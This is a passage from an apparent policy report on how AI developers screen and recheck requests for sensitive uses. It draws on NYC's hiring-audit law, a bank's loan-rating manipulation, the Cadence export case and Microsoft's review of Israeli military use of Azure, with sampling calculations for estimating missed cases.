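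Vague answers are common even on forms designed to prevent them. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied a form with 23 open-ended questions that more than 300 public bodies use when buying AI. They read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who sold or bought AI systems. Vendors often treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation, and many answers lacked the detail about design and testing that buyers needed. The coalition behind the form mainly checks whether the answers are complete, so a vendor can pass by answering every question with something that sounds good.

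Vendors had other reasons to hold back, including legal risk and competitors' access to many of the forms. An internal intake form is confidential, so it should draw fuller answers. Kuehnert and colleagues concluded that the forms were more useful for starting a conversation than for assessing a system. This suggests that when a purpose statement is vague, triage reviewers should return it with one specific question.

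### When employers decide whether a law applies

New York City has tried self-classification on a large scale by letting employers decide whether Local Law 144 covers their automated hiring and promotion tools. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use covered tools to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post the results and notify candidates. A tool is covered if it replaces or "substantially assists" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

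In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. According to *Null Compliance*, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers emailed employers to check whether the search had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

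These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have notified applicants by email. The students spent no more than 30 minutes on each employer, so they could have missed a page. When employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, an outsider can't distinguish one that has nothing to report from one that failed to report.

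The rule's wording makes the problem worse because coverage depends on how much weight recruiters give to the tool's score. The law may cover only one of two employers that use the same tool, and an employer could leave its scope by describing its hiring process differently, without changing the tool. Any policy that exempts tools for merely assisting people, including Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, invites the same tactic.

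Employers may also have withheld bad results. The published audits compared how often the tools selected people from different groups. American practice treats selecting one group less than 80% as often as another as a possible sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below that threshold. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An AI developer should therefore ask for every test a team has run, rather than let the team choose which results to attach.

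The city's enforcement would have caught little of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by state auditors. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, but the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department.

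Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. The department's check therefore left out every employer that had decided the law did not apply. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is not very reassuring, since most of the test calls had been misrouted. The department agreed to improve its handling of complaints, but declined to research why it received so few or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

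Like DLA Piper, Timko and Schmidt's firm sells help with complying, so both have a reason to stress the risk of enforcement, but the figures come from the state auditors. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained more money and staff, a new research division and a more aggressive commissioner. WilmerHale now advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

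The New York figures are good evidence that self-classification can leave a regulator unable to tell who is avoiding it, but weaker evidence of how many people are.

### Answers tuned to a cut-off

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied records of 242,011 loan applications at a large European bank. The records showed each answer before and after somebody changed it, which the New York researchers couldn't see. Loan officers entered a customer's details, and software rated the application from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected it if the rating was worse than a cut-off. Officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the details and try again. They could earn a bonus of up to 25% of salary, which depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on whether customers repaid them.

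The bank moved the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, after the financial crisis began, and left the officers' targets unchanged.

| | Cut-off at 14 | Cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts if the first rating just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average attempts if the first rating just failed | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Defaults among loans accepted at the cut-off after one or two attempts | 7.1% | 7.8% |
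| Defaults among loans accepted at the cut-off after more than two attempts | 12.2% | 10.1% |

Loan officers made more attempts when an application had narrowly failed, and when the cut-off moved, the jump in attempts moved with it. At the cut-off, loans that took many attempts defaulted more often than others with the same rating, which suggests that most of the changes were not honest corrections, though some must have been. Two or three ratings away, the difference in defaults nearly vanished.

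In one case, an officer entered a customer's debts as €23,000 and got a rating of 12, which failed. The officer raised the customer's monthly income by €50 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. When the officer changed the debts to €19,000, it failed again, so the officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

Officers could leave out a debt more easily than they could invent income, because the bank required documents such as a salary certificate. The bank checked documents on a random sample of loans, but that would hardly reveal a debt with no document in the file. Its main systems also deleted every attempt except the last, so they showed 13% of applications below the cut-off, although 20% of all attempts had fallen below it. Berg and colleagues found the deleted attempts in a separate risk management system that most officers didn't know was recording them.

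An AI developer should therefore keep every version of a requester's intake form. It should base triage on the first answers, because the bank's first rating predicted defaults and later changes to it did not. If a requester changes "yes" to "no", a person should ask what changed in the system. Anthropic goes further with security firms that want to use its models for clients by not letting them edit or withdraw an application after submitting it.

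Berg, Puri and Rocholl reported in a later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), that manipulation was widespread and that officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year. They estimated that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Most people who submit AI requests have far less practice than a loan officer who scores dozens of customers, so they may be less skilled at tuning their answers, but a sales team close to a year-end target is under much the same pressure.

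### A customer under another name

Cadence, an American company that sells chip design tools, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to breaking export controls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. In February 2015, the US government put a Chinese military university on a list of organisations to which exports require a licence. Cadence's export control officer told staff the same day.

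Three months later, the company's head of sales in China emailed colleagues telling them to refer to the customer in English as Central South CAD Center, and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees of the Chinese subsidiary hid the products' destination from compliance staff, though some had installed equipment on the university's campus. Staff involved in the sales also earned commission.

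Cadence supplied the customer at least 59 times before ending the relationship in September 2020 because of the customer's links with the university. The next month, it let the customer transfer its contracts to Phytium, a closely connected chip company that served as a friendlier channel (see the table of avoidance). Cadence stopped selling to Phytium in 2021 after an internal review.

Some of the contracts listed the university as the work site, so anyone who compared them with the customer's name on the sales records would have had reason to ask questions. But Cadence had only one export control officer at the time, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence’s $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks*, and one person could hardly have read every contract. Searching for the university's name in both languages would have been more realistic.

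The case shows that staff can know about a sensitive customer for years without the responsible reviewer finding out. However, it is far more serious than a product team calling a ranking tool an "assistant", and the investigators had powers that AI developers lack.

### What shading does to the catch rate

Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described parts of their intake or review process, but those descriptions don't include how often requesters give misleading answers. The rates below are therefore invented.

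In the running example, 100 of 2,500 requests need escalated review, and triage flags 90% of them at the strict threshold. If requesters shade 20 of the 100 and triage flags only 40% of those, it flags 8 shaded requests and 72 of the other 80, for a total of 80 instead of 90. If reviewers find the problem in 90% of flagged requests, they catch 72 problems instead of 81.

People with harmless requests want to avoid review too. In the last column of the table, requesters also shade a fifth of the 2,400 requests that don't need review, which cuts the false-alarm rate for that fifth from 15% to 5%.

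| | No shading | 20 sensitive requests shaded | A fifth of all requests shaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the 100 needing review | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 360 | 360 | 312 |
| Total flagged | 450 | 440 | 392 |
| Yield | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Problems caught, of 100 | 81 | 72 | 72 |

If requesters slightly understate how sensitive all their requests are, the review team gets 13% fewer cases, and the same share of those cases need review as before. A manager who watched only those two figures would probably conclude that the process had become more efficient, although it was catching nine fewer problems a year.

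The calculation may be too optimistic, because reviewers will also find it harder to spot a problem in a shaded file. If their detection rate for the 8 shaded requests is 60%, they catch about 70 problems in total.

A developer can compare the cost of reducing shading with that of lowering the threshold. Moving to the looser threshold cost about $210,000 for each extra request caught. When a requester stops shading, the chance of a catch rises from 40% to 90%. That is half a catch on average, worth about $105,000 at the same rate. A measure that persuaded 10 of the 20 to answer honestly would therefore cost less per catch than the looser threshold if it cost under about $1 million a year.

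### Checking answers against other records

Independent evidence works best when an outsider already keeps the record, so Anthropic prefers registries and certificate issuers. At the bank, officers made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account activity that officers couldn't alter. However, documents mostly prove that something exists. A firm can show its licence, but it can't document that a client will never use a score to dismiss someone.

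Suppose it takes half an hour to check the two most important answers on a form. Checking the 2,060 requests that triage clears when requesters shade their answers on 20 sensitive ones would take 1,030 hours, or about $100,000 at the earlier rate of $100 an hour. This would pay for itself if it caught one more request every two years. It would also delay all 2,060 requests, nearly all of them harmless, so a developer might check only those that one different answer would have escalated.

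Contracts and technical records are better for finding what a requester left out, because people write them for purposes other than the review. A salesperson who calls a tool an aid for recruiters may have promised the client in writing that it will halve the recruitment team. An engineer who says an agent can't spend money will have trouble hiding its permission to issue refunds. Checking a request against these records takes longer than looking up a certificate, and reviewers need access to sales and engineering systems. A language model could compare the request with the contract and quote the passages that conflict.

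Once salespeople learn that reviewers read the contracts, some may make their promises by phone. A reviewer can counter this by calling the client and asking how its staff will use the tool. The call may annoy the salesperson, but it takes little effort and is hard to prepare for.

### Signatures, audits and penalties

Having a named officer sign every form takes very little time, about 210 hours a year for 2,500 forms at five minutes each. The developer gets a second reader and someone to hold responsible. But a signature is worth little if the signer has the same incentives as the requester. At Cadence, the head of sales in China, who would have been a natural person to sign for the customer, told staff to disguise the customer's name.

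The signer should therefore be someone whose pay does not depend on the deal, and should be held responsible for ignoring obvious warnings as well as for lying. US export law has a similar standard. The Commerce Department's export control bureau counted 56 violations in which Cadence's subsidiary had at least "reason to know" about the problem. If a developer applies such a standard harshly, signers will protect themselves by asking for more evidence, and will take longer to sign.

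Random audits can find slanted descriptions that the documents alone would not reveal, if auditors talk to users and watch the system in use. The bank's random checks evidently didn't stop its officers, and New York City's check never reached employers that had excluded themselves. A developer should draw its sample from requests that triage cleared, including those whose requesters declared that the policy did not apply.

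How large a penalty needs to be depends on what the requester gains and on the chance of getting caught. If *G* is the gain from avoiding review and *q* is the chance that the developer discovers it, shading doesn't pay when the penalty is greater than

***G* / *q***

In the earlier example, the delay from a review cost $2,000. Suppose the developer audits 5% of cleared requests and an audit reveals shading half the time. Then *q* is 2.5%, and the penalty would have to exceed $80,000, which no reasonable employer would impose for one misleading answer. If the developer audits 20% and an audit reveals shading three times out of four, *q* is 15% and the necessary penalty falls to about $13,300. A seller who risks losing a large commission stands to gain more than $2,000 by shading, so the penalty would have to be larger still.

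New York's fines show that penalties are weak when violations are unlikely to be detected. The fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts all year. But *Null Compliance* points out that an employer that posts an audit with bad results may face a discrimination claim that costs much more. Its lawyers could reasonably advise it to stay silent and risk the fine.

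Heavy penalties also have side effects. Takáts's argument about banks that report everything applies to requesters too, since a team that fears punishment for a wrong "no" may answer "yes" to every question. People who discover an honest mistake after launch may keep quiet about it. A developer could reserve penalties for deliberately slanted answers and promise not to punish anyone who voluntarily corrects an answer.

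Changing the reward may be more practical. The bank's officers had no stake in a loan after making it, because another department took it over. A developer could hold back part of a sales commission, or not count a launch towards a team's targets, until someone confirms that the actual use matches the form. Managers will dislike this because it delays their own results, but it gives requesters a reason to answer accurately.

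### Whether to publish the scoring

If requesters know the scoring, they can adjust their answers to suit it. Canada publishes its points, so a department can work out which answer would move its system down a level. Hiding the scoring makes this harder only if requesters can't test different answers. The bank's officers didn't need to know the formula, because the software gave them a new result after every change.

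When the rules are secret, honest teams also can't tell which features to redesign before they apply, and outsiders can't find mistakes such as the one in Canada's weights. Experienced requesters will gradually learn the rules anyway, which gives them an advantage over newcomers.

Developers should probably publish the triggers and keep the details of any points system private. A trigger such as "the output affects who gets hired" is hard to avoid without telling a fairly plain lie. Under a points system, a requester can get below the cut-off by slightly understating three answers, and could defend each one. The bank's figures fit this. After the cut-off moved to 11, officers made more attempts for applications first rated 12 to 14, but fewer for most of those rated 15 or worse, which had become harder to bring within the cut-off.

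### A quick path for honest requesters

The other way to discourage shading is to make review less unpleasant. If requesters who disclose a trigger get an answer in two days when their case matches a precedent, the delay might cost $500 instead of $2,000. With a 15% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter shading would then fall from about $13,300 to $3,300, which is closer to what a requester would lose through a reduced bonus.

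A developer can promise an answer within two days only if its reviewers have spare time. At $100 an hour, an extra reviewer who works 2,000 hours a year costs $200,000. By the earlier calculation, that is worthwhile if faster service persuades two of the 20 shaders to answer honestly, even before counting what the reviewer finds. Nobody has tested whether faster service would persuade them. It seems more likely to work on product teams in a hurry than on people who expect a refusal, and Cadence's sales staff would not have revealed their customer to get a quicker answer.

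The developer should also let teams ask for advice before they submit a request, without holding the question against them. Some teams will use the conversation to find out which answers to avoid. A reviewer who keeps a note of what the team described can compare it with the form the team later submits.

Requesters will try to get onto the quick path by claiming that their case matches a precedent, and some will leave out an awkward difference, such as a prison's plan to scan visitors. Reviewers should therefore choose the precedent themselves and have the requester list every difference from it. If the requester lists none, reviewers can ask the customer.

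## Rechecking approvals and finding what was missed

An intake form that was accurate when a team submitted it can be wrong two years later, because the customer has found another use for the system or a war has broken out. Triage staff and reviewers also make mistakes that nobody notices at the time. A developer therefore has to recheck the uses it approved and search the requests it didn't escalate for any it should have.

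### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. One of the joint reports, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. According to the report, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then helped the unit set up a separate area within Azure. This let the unit store the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of suspects whose calls it had kept on its own servers. Three intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the army plan airstrikes in Gaza,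 while several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company's work with the unit was on cybersecurity, and that it had never known of anyone using its services to surveil civilians. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once that year. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that its staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found no evidence that the defence ministry had used Microsoft's technology to harm people or broken the company's terms. After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, before that review had finished, Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found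 evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including information about the ministry's Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry.

Microsoft has not specified every element it confirmed. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported for The Guardian that the company told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated its terms by storing the surveillance data. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, is more guarded. It confirms the September findings and mentions that the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but not how the ministry answered. Microsoft also announced five follow-up steps:

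- a stronger review before it signs contracts related to national security
- a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the US
- periodic reviews of its policies as projects and events change, with a fresh look at what triggers added due diligence and clearer escalation paths between expert teams
- more guidance for employees on acceptable uses and on when to escalate a question
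- more ways for employees to report concerns, including an anonymous channel.

Human Rights Watch called the September decision an important first step in *Israel/Palestine* (2025) and, with five partners, urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities. In May 2026, Access Now, a digital rights group, objected that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended, which remained active, or what safeguards it had added. The EFF signed the same demand but still credited Microsoft for acting, and contrasted it with Google and Amazon.

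The June summary left those questions open. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains in *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) that the summary lacks a method, specific findings and deadlines. It supports a shareholder proposal for a report on how well Microsoft's human rights checks work. A similar proposal failed in December 2025 with just over 26% of the vote, and shareholders are due to vote again on December 8, 2026.

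Even less is public about how the arrangement began. In its summary, Microsoft doesn't say whether anyone reviewed it in 2021 or 2022, what purpose the unit gave, or whether the sensitive uses team ever saw it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether triage missed the request, reviewers wrongly approved it, or reviewers rightly approved a use that later changed. Only rechecking could have caught a later change.

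### What business records can reveal

Neither Microsoft nor its investigators opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Such records can show how much storage a customer buys, in which country, and which AI services it runs, but not whose calls a file contains or what an officer did after listening to it. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that the investigation did not establish exactly what the military stored or how it used it. The investors criticise Microsoft for not addressing whether the data helped choose targets. Storage bills could hardly have shown that, though employees' messages might have.

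The first review found nothing, though the records were still enough for Microsoft to act within six weeks of announcing the second. One reason for the difference is that the second review had a specific allegation to check, with a named unit, a type of file and a country. Smith acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

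IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from a business and human rights institute, offers a harsher explanation, which is that the best-informed employees were the least forthcoming in the first review. This fits with what the Israeli newspaper Globes reported, as cited by The Decoder: Microsoft examined whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026. Microsoft's summary doesn't mention the departure or any concealment, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

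A recheck should compare bills and usage records with the stated purpose before anyone interviews staff. According to the leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Dutch servers by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200, and a large customer may have ordinary reasons to store a lot. But a reviewer who saw that figure next to a stated purpose of "cybersecurity" would have good reason to ask what the files were. A developer that promises not to read its customers' content can still require them by contract to answer such questions or to admit an independent auditor.

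Scheduled assessments can miss a case like this because of their scope. *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (Smith, Hart and colleagues, 2023), conducted by the law firm Foley Hoag, examined what Microsoft licenses to US police and immigration agencies, but excluded its business with the military and all specific contracts. It found Microsoft's responsibility more concrete where its consultants had helped build a product than where it only supplied a platform. If +972 Magazine is right that engineers were in daily contact with Unit 8200, their work was closer to consulting, although Microsoft calls the relationship a standard commercial one. A developer can also check its records of engineering hours without opening a customer's files.

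### What should reopen an approval

| Change | Example | Where the developer can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| New purpose | A prison starts scanning visitors as well as prisoners | Contract changes, support requests, the customer's own report |
| New users | A health assistant for adults opens to teenagers | The launch request |
| New capability | An office assistant starts to remember earlier conversations | The developer's release plans |
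| Sharp growth | A customer stores three times as much as it forecast | Bills and usage records |
| Conflict or political change | War begins where the customer operates | The news, and a list of approvals by country |
| Complaint | An employee or journalist describes a forbidden use | Reporting channels and press enquiries |

Reviewers can identify some of these changes in advance by recording whom and what their evidence covers. Microsoft first released Copilot Health to selected US adults because its pre-release user research had covered the same group. That research did not include teenagers, so reviewers should note in the file that opening the product to them is a reason to reopen the approval.

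A new capability can affect hundreds of approvals at once, for example when a developer replaces the underlying model. Because reviewing every approval again would be impractical, policy staff can identify which intake answers the change could alter and search the files for those answers. If the new model can send messages outside the organisation, staff would recheck the uses whose requesters had said their system could not.

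Growth in use is easy to measure but is weak evidence of a problem, since most customers who use a product more do so because they like it. The investors cite reports that the US immigration agency ICE tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025. That doesn't prove misuse, but whoever approved the original use may have expected much less of it. A developer could ask customers to forecast their use when they apply, then reopen the approval if use passes three times the forecast. If 10% of 1,500 active approvals passed that limit in a year, checking each for an hour would take only 150 hours.

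Microsoft's critics stress war most as a reason to recheck approvals. In the first weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government limited emergency support for rescuing hostages, reviewing requests individually and approving some but not others. It has not disclosed whether it also rechecked arrangements made before the war. Human Rights Watch argues that companies should apply stricter checks in any conflict, under United Nations principles that Microsoft endorses. To do this quickly, a developer needs a list of its approvals by country and type of customer before a war starts.

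### Expiry, fixed purposes and withdrawal

These triggers work only if somebody notices the change. An approval with an expiry date ends unless the customer renews it, so the developer can ask questions at renewal even if nobody has noticed a change. If Microsoft had given Unit 8200 a two-year approval at the end of 2021, it would have come up for renewal nearly three months into the war.

Renewals accumulate, however. Suppose reviewers approve 400 requests a year and each approval lasts one year. By the sixth year, even if half of the 2,000 uses approved earlier have ended, 1,000 approvals need renewing. At four hours each, that takes 4,000 hours, compared with the 9,000 that the team in the running example spends on new requests. Reviewers may also start approving renewals without checking them carefully, just as clinicians paid less attention to repeated reminders. Expiry dates therefore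 make most sense for the uses with the highest stakes, such as policing and military work.

A developer can also limit an approval to one purpose. Microsoft's working group did this for the two prison uses of face recognition, and Anthropic makes security firms apply again for each service they want to offer clients. The customer has no paperwork while its use stays the same, and a new purpose is clearly a breach. But the developer relies on the customer to report the change, and a customer that is going beyond its approved purpose has the least reason to report it.

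Third, the developer can keep the right to narrow or withdraw access. Anthropic's usage policy lets the company limit, suspend or cut off a customer it only suspects of a violation. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some of the ministry's services and left the others in place. But a withdrawal comes after the use has begun and may not end it. According to press reports that Microsoft mentions in its summary, the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

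Anthropic's right, as its policy describes it, also depends on a suspected violation, and a use that war has made more dangerous may not violate anything. A developer that wants to reopen approvals in such cases should say so in the contract, because a customer will reasonably object if it changes the terms of an approval without warning.

Developers could sensibly limit every approval to its stated purpose, add expiry dates for a few high-stakes uses, and reserve the right to reopen any approval when one of the six changes occurs.

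### Reports from employees

In November 2025, Microsoft added a section called "Trusted Technology Review" to its internal reporting portal, according to GeekWire, which obtained Smith's message to staff. Employees can use it to report, anonymously if they choose, practices they believe violate company policy on developing or deploying technology. Microsoft's policy against retaliation applies. A dedicated group follows up on the reports and passes them to other teams where necessary. Microsoft plans to cover the channel in its annual training for all staff.

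Local staff can notice things that staff at headquarters can't. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know what the unit was storing, but could easily have guessed once they heard that its servers had run out of space for audio files. IHRB notes that journalism, followed by a legal review, led Microsoft to act, rather than criticism from its own staff.

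Employees will use a reporting channel only if they trust it. The investors say staff had raised the same risks since 2024, and that in 2025 Microsoft fired four workers who had joined protests. To the investors, the firings appear retaliatory, and they worry that others will be deterred from reporting. The National reports that protesters occupied Smith's office that August. A company can discipline people for occupying an office without punishing anyone for filing a report, but an engineer deciding whether to file one may not find that distinction reassuring.

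Some of the employees who know most may be unable to report it, because holding another government's security clearance may legally require them to keep its secrets from colleagues at headquarters. That is presumably one reason Microsoft is reviewing how it manages clearances. An anonymous form doesn't remove this duty, so before signing the contract, the developer should find out what its local staff will be allowed to tell it.

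Anonymous reports often lack a crucial detail. The portal should let investigators send questions back without learning who wrote the report.

### Estimating misses with a random sample

A developer can look for missed requests without waiting for a complaint. In the running example, triage at the strict threshold leaves 2,050 requests unflagged, 10 of which needed escalated review. The developer doesn't know how many it missed or which ones, but it can have specialists examine a random sample of the unflagged requests.

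If it draws *n* requests, each of the 10 has an *n*/2,050 chance of being among them. The chance that the sample includes at least one is therefore about

**1 − (1 − *n* / 2,050)¹⁰**

The chance of finding at least one missed request is 39% with a sample of 100 and 79% with a sample of 300. A developer that samples 100 requests will probably find none, even though triage missed a tenth of the requests that needed review.

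Even if a sample of 300 unflagged requests contains no misses, the rest may. If 1% of all unflagged requests had needed review, a sample of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). With the usual 95% confidence, the developer can conclude only that the rate is no higher than about 1%, which could still mean some 20 missed requests. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit for any sample with no misses.

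Finding one miss in a sample of 300 also leaves the total uncertain. It suggests about 7 misses among the 2,050, but the true number could plausibly be between 1 and nearly 40. Since triage caught 90, its catch rate could be between about 70% and 99%. Combining samples from several years narrows this range if the intake questions and rules stay the same.

Full 20-hour reviews of 300 requests would take 6,000 hours, two-thirds of the team's annual hours. But an auditor only has to decide whether each request should have gone to review. If that takes two hours, including a call to the requester, the whole sample takes 600 hours. The call is important because an auditor who reads only the form will repeat any mistake that the form caused.

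Auditors may also overlook unflagged requests that needed review, because people tend to miss what they rarely see. Only about 1 in 200 unflagged requests needed review, compared with 1 in 5 flagged ones. To counter this, the developer can mix some previously escalated requests into the sample, as with planted test cases, without telling the auditors which they are.

A sample of unflagged requests finds only the misses that triage caused. Reviewers' mistakes may be more serious because they involve requests that already looked risky. If 90 flagged requests have a problem and reviewers find it in 90% of them, they wrongly approve the other 9. Suppose they approve 400 requests in total. A second team that rechecks 60 of these at random has about a 77% chance of including at least one of the 9, nearly as high as the chance of including a miss in a sample of 300 unflagged requests. At 20 hours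 each, the 60 rechecks take 1,200 hours.

### When to sample risky groups more heavily

Misses are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose 250 of the 2,050 unflagged requests seem riskier because they scored just below a cut-off, involve customers in conflict areas, or came from business units that rarely escalate requests. Suppose also that these 250 include 6 of the 10 misses. A simple random sample of 300 would find one or two misses on average. If the developer instead draws 150 from the riskier group and 150 from the other 1,800, it can expect to find about four.

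It then has to weight the results. Each miss found in the riskier group counts as about 1.7 misses (250/150), and each miss found in the rest counts as 12 (1,800/150). If auditors find four misses, all in the riskier group, the estimated total is about 7. Applying the unweighted rate of 4 in 300 to all 2,050 requests would give about 27.

Sampling a group more heavily makes sense when a miss in it could do severe harm, or when the group is new and triage has no track record with it. But the developer then learns less about everything else. If a sample of 150 from the other 1,800 requests contains no misses, there could still be up to 36 among the 1,800. A simple random sample would have included about 263 of those requests and, if it contained no misses, would have lowered that limit to about 20. The developer should always keep some simple random sampling, because its beliefs about which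 groups are risky often shaped its triage rules too.

### Six measures and how they mislead

A review team can follow its own performance with a few figures, but each can improve while the process gets worse.

| Measure | What it tells a manager | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated misses | How many unflagged requests needed review | Small samples often find none; auditors may repeat triage's mistakes |
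| Yield | The share of flagged requests that needed review | Rises when triage flags only obvious cases |
| Time to decision | How long requesters wait | Improves when reviewers skim; leaves out cases still open |
| Agreement between reviewers | Whether the same request would get the same answer | Looks high when nearly everything passes; reviewers can share a mistake |
| Overturned decisions | How often a second look changes the result | Stays low if nobody looks again |
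| Incidents traced back to triage | Which misses led to harm | Comes years late and depends on someone noticing |

Yield is probably the most tempting figure to improve. If triage flagged only 50 requests and 45 of them needed review, the yield would be 90% instead of 20%, but triage would miss 55 of the 100 requests that needed review.

Agreement needs a correction for chance. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of requests. Even if they decided at random, they would agree 82% of the time, because both would approve 81% and both would refuse 1%. If they actually agree on 88%, they have covered only a third of the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

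**(88 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 33%**

If most overturned decisions come from appeals, they can push reviewers towards leniency. A customer can appeal a refusal, but someone who loses a benefit because of an approved system usually doesn't know that a review took place. A developer should therefore count successful appeals separately from the decisions it overturns in its own rechecks.

Incident counts depend on what the developer records and on who looks for problems. Microsoft says outside researchers found a flaw in Copilot that let attackers open files without leaving an entry in the main audit log. A second logging system had recorded the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million logs, and it found no evidence of harm to customers. In the Israeli case, more than three years passed between the meeting with Nadella and the first public report of what the unit was storing, and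 a count of incidents would have shown nothing wrong for most of that time.

Developers publish very little of this information. Microsoft gives the number and types of its sensitive use cases, but its account of the program includes no yield, decision times or estimate of misses. Meta has published how many reviews it conducts, but not how often its auditors overturn automated decisions. Anthropic comes closest to publishing decision times. It gives target times for its security program and warns that one tier is running late, but it doesn't publish the actual waits. A developer that wanted to publish something useful to outsiders could start with its estimated misses and the size of the sample behind them.
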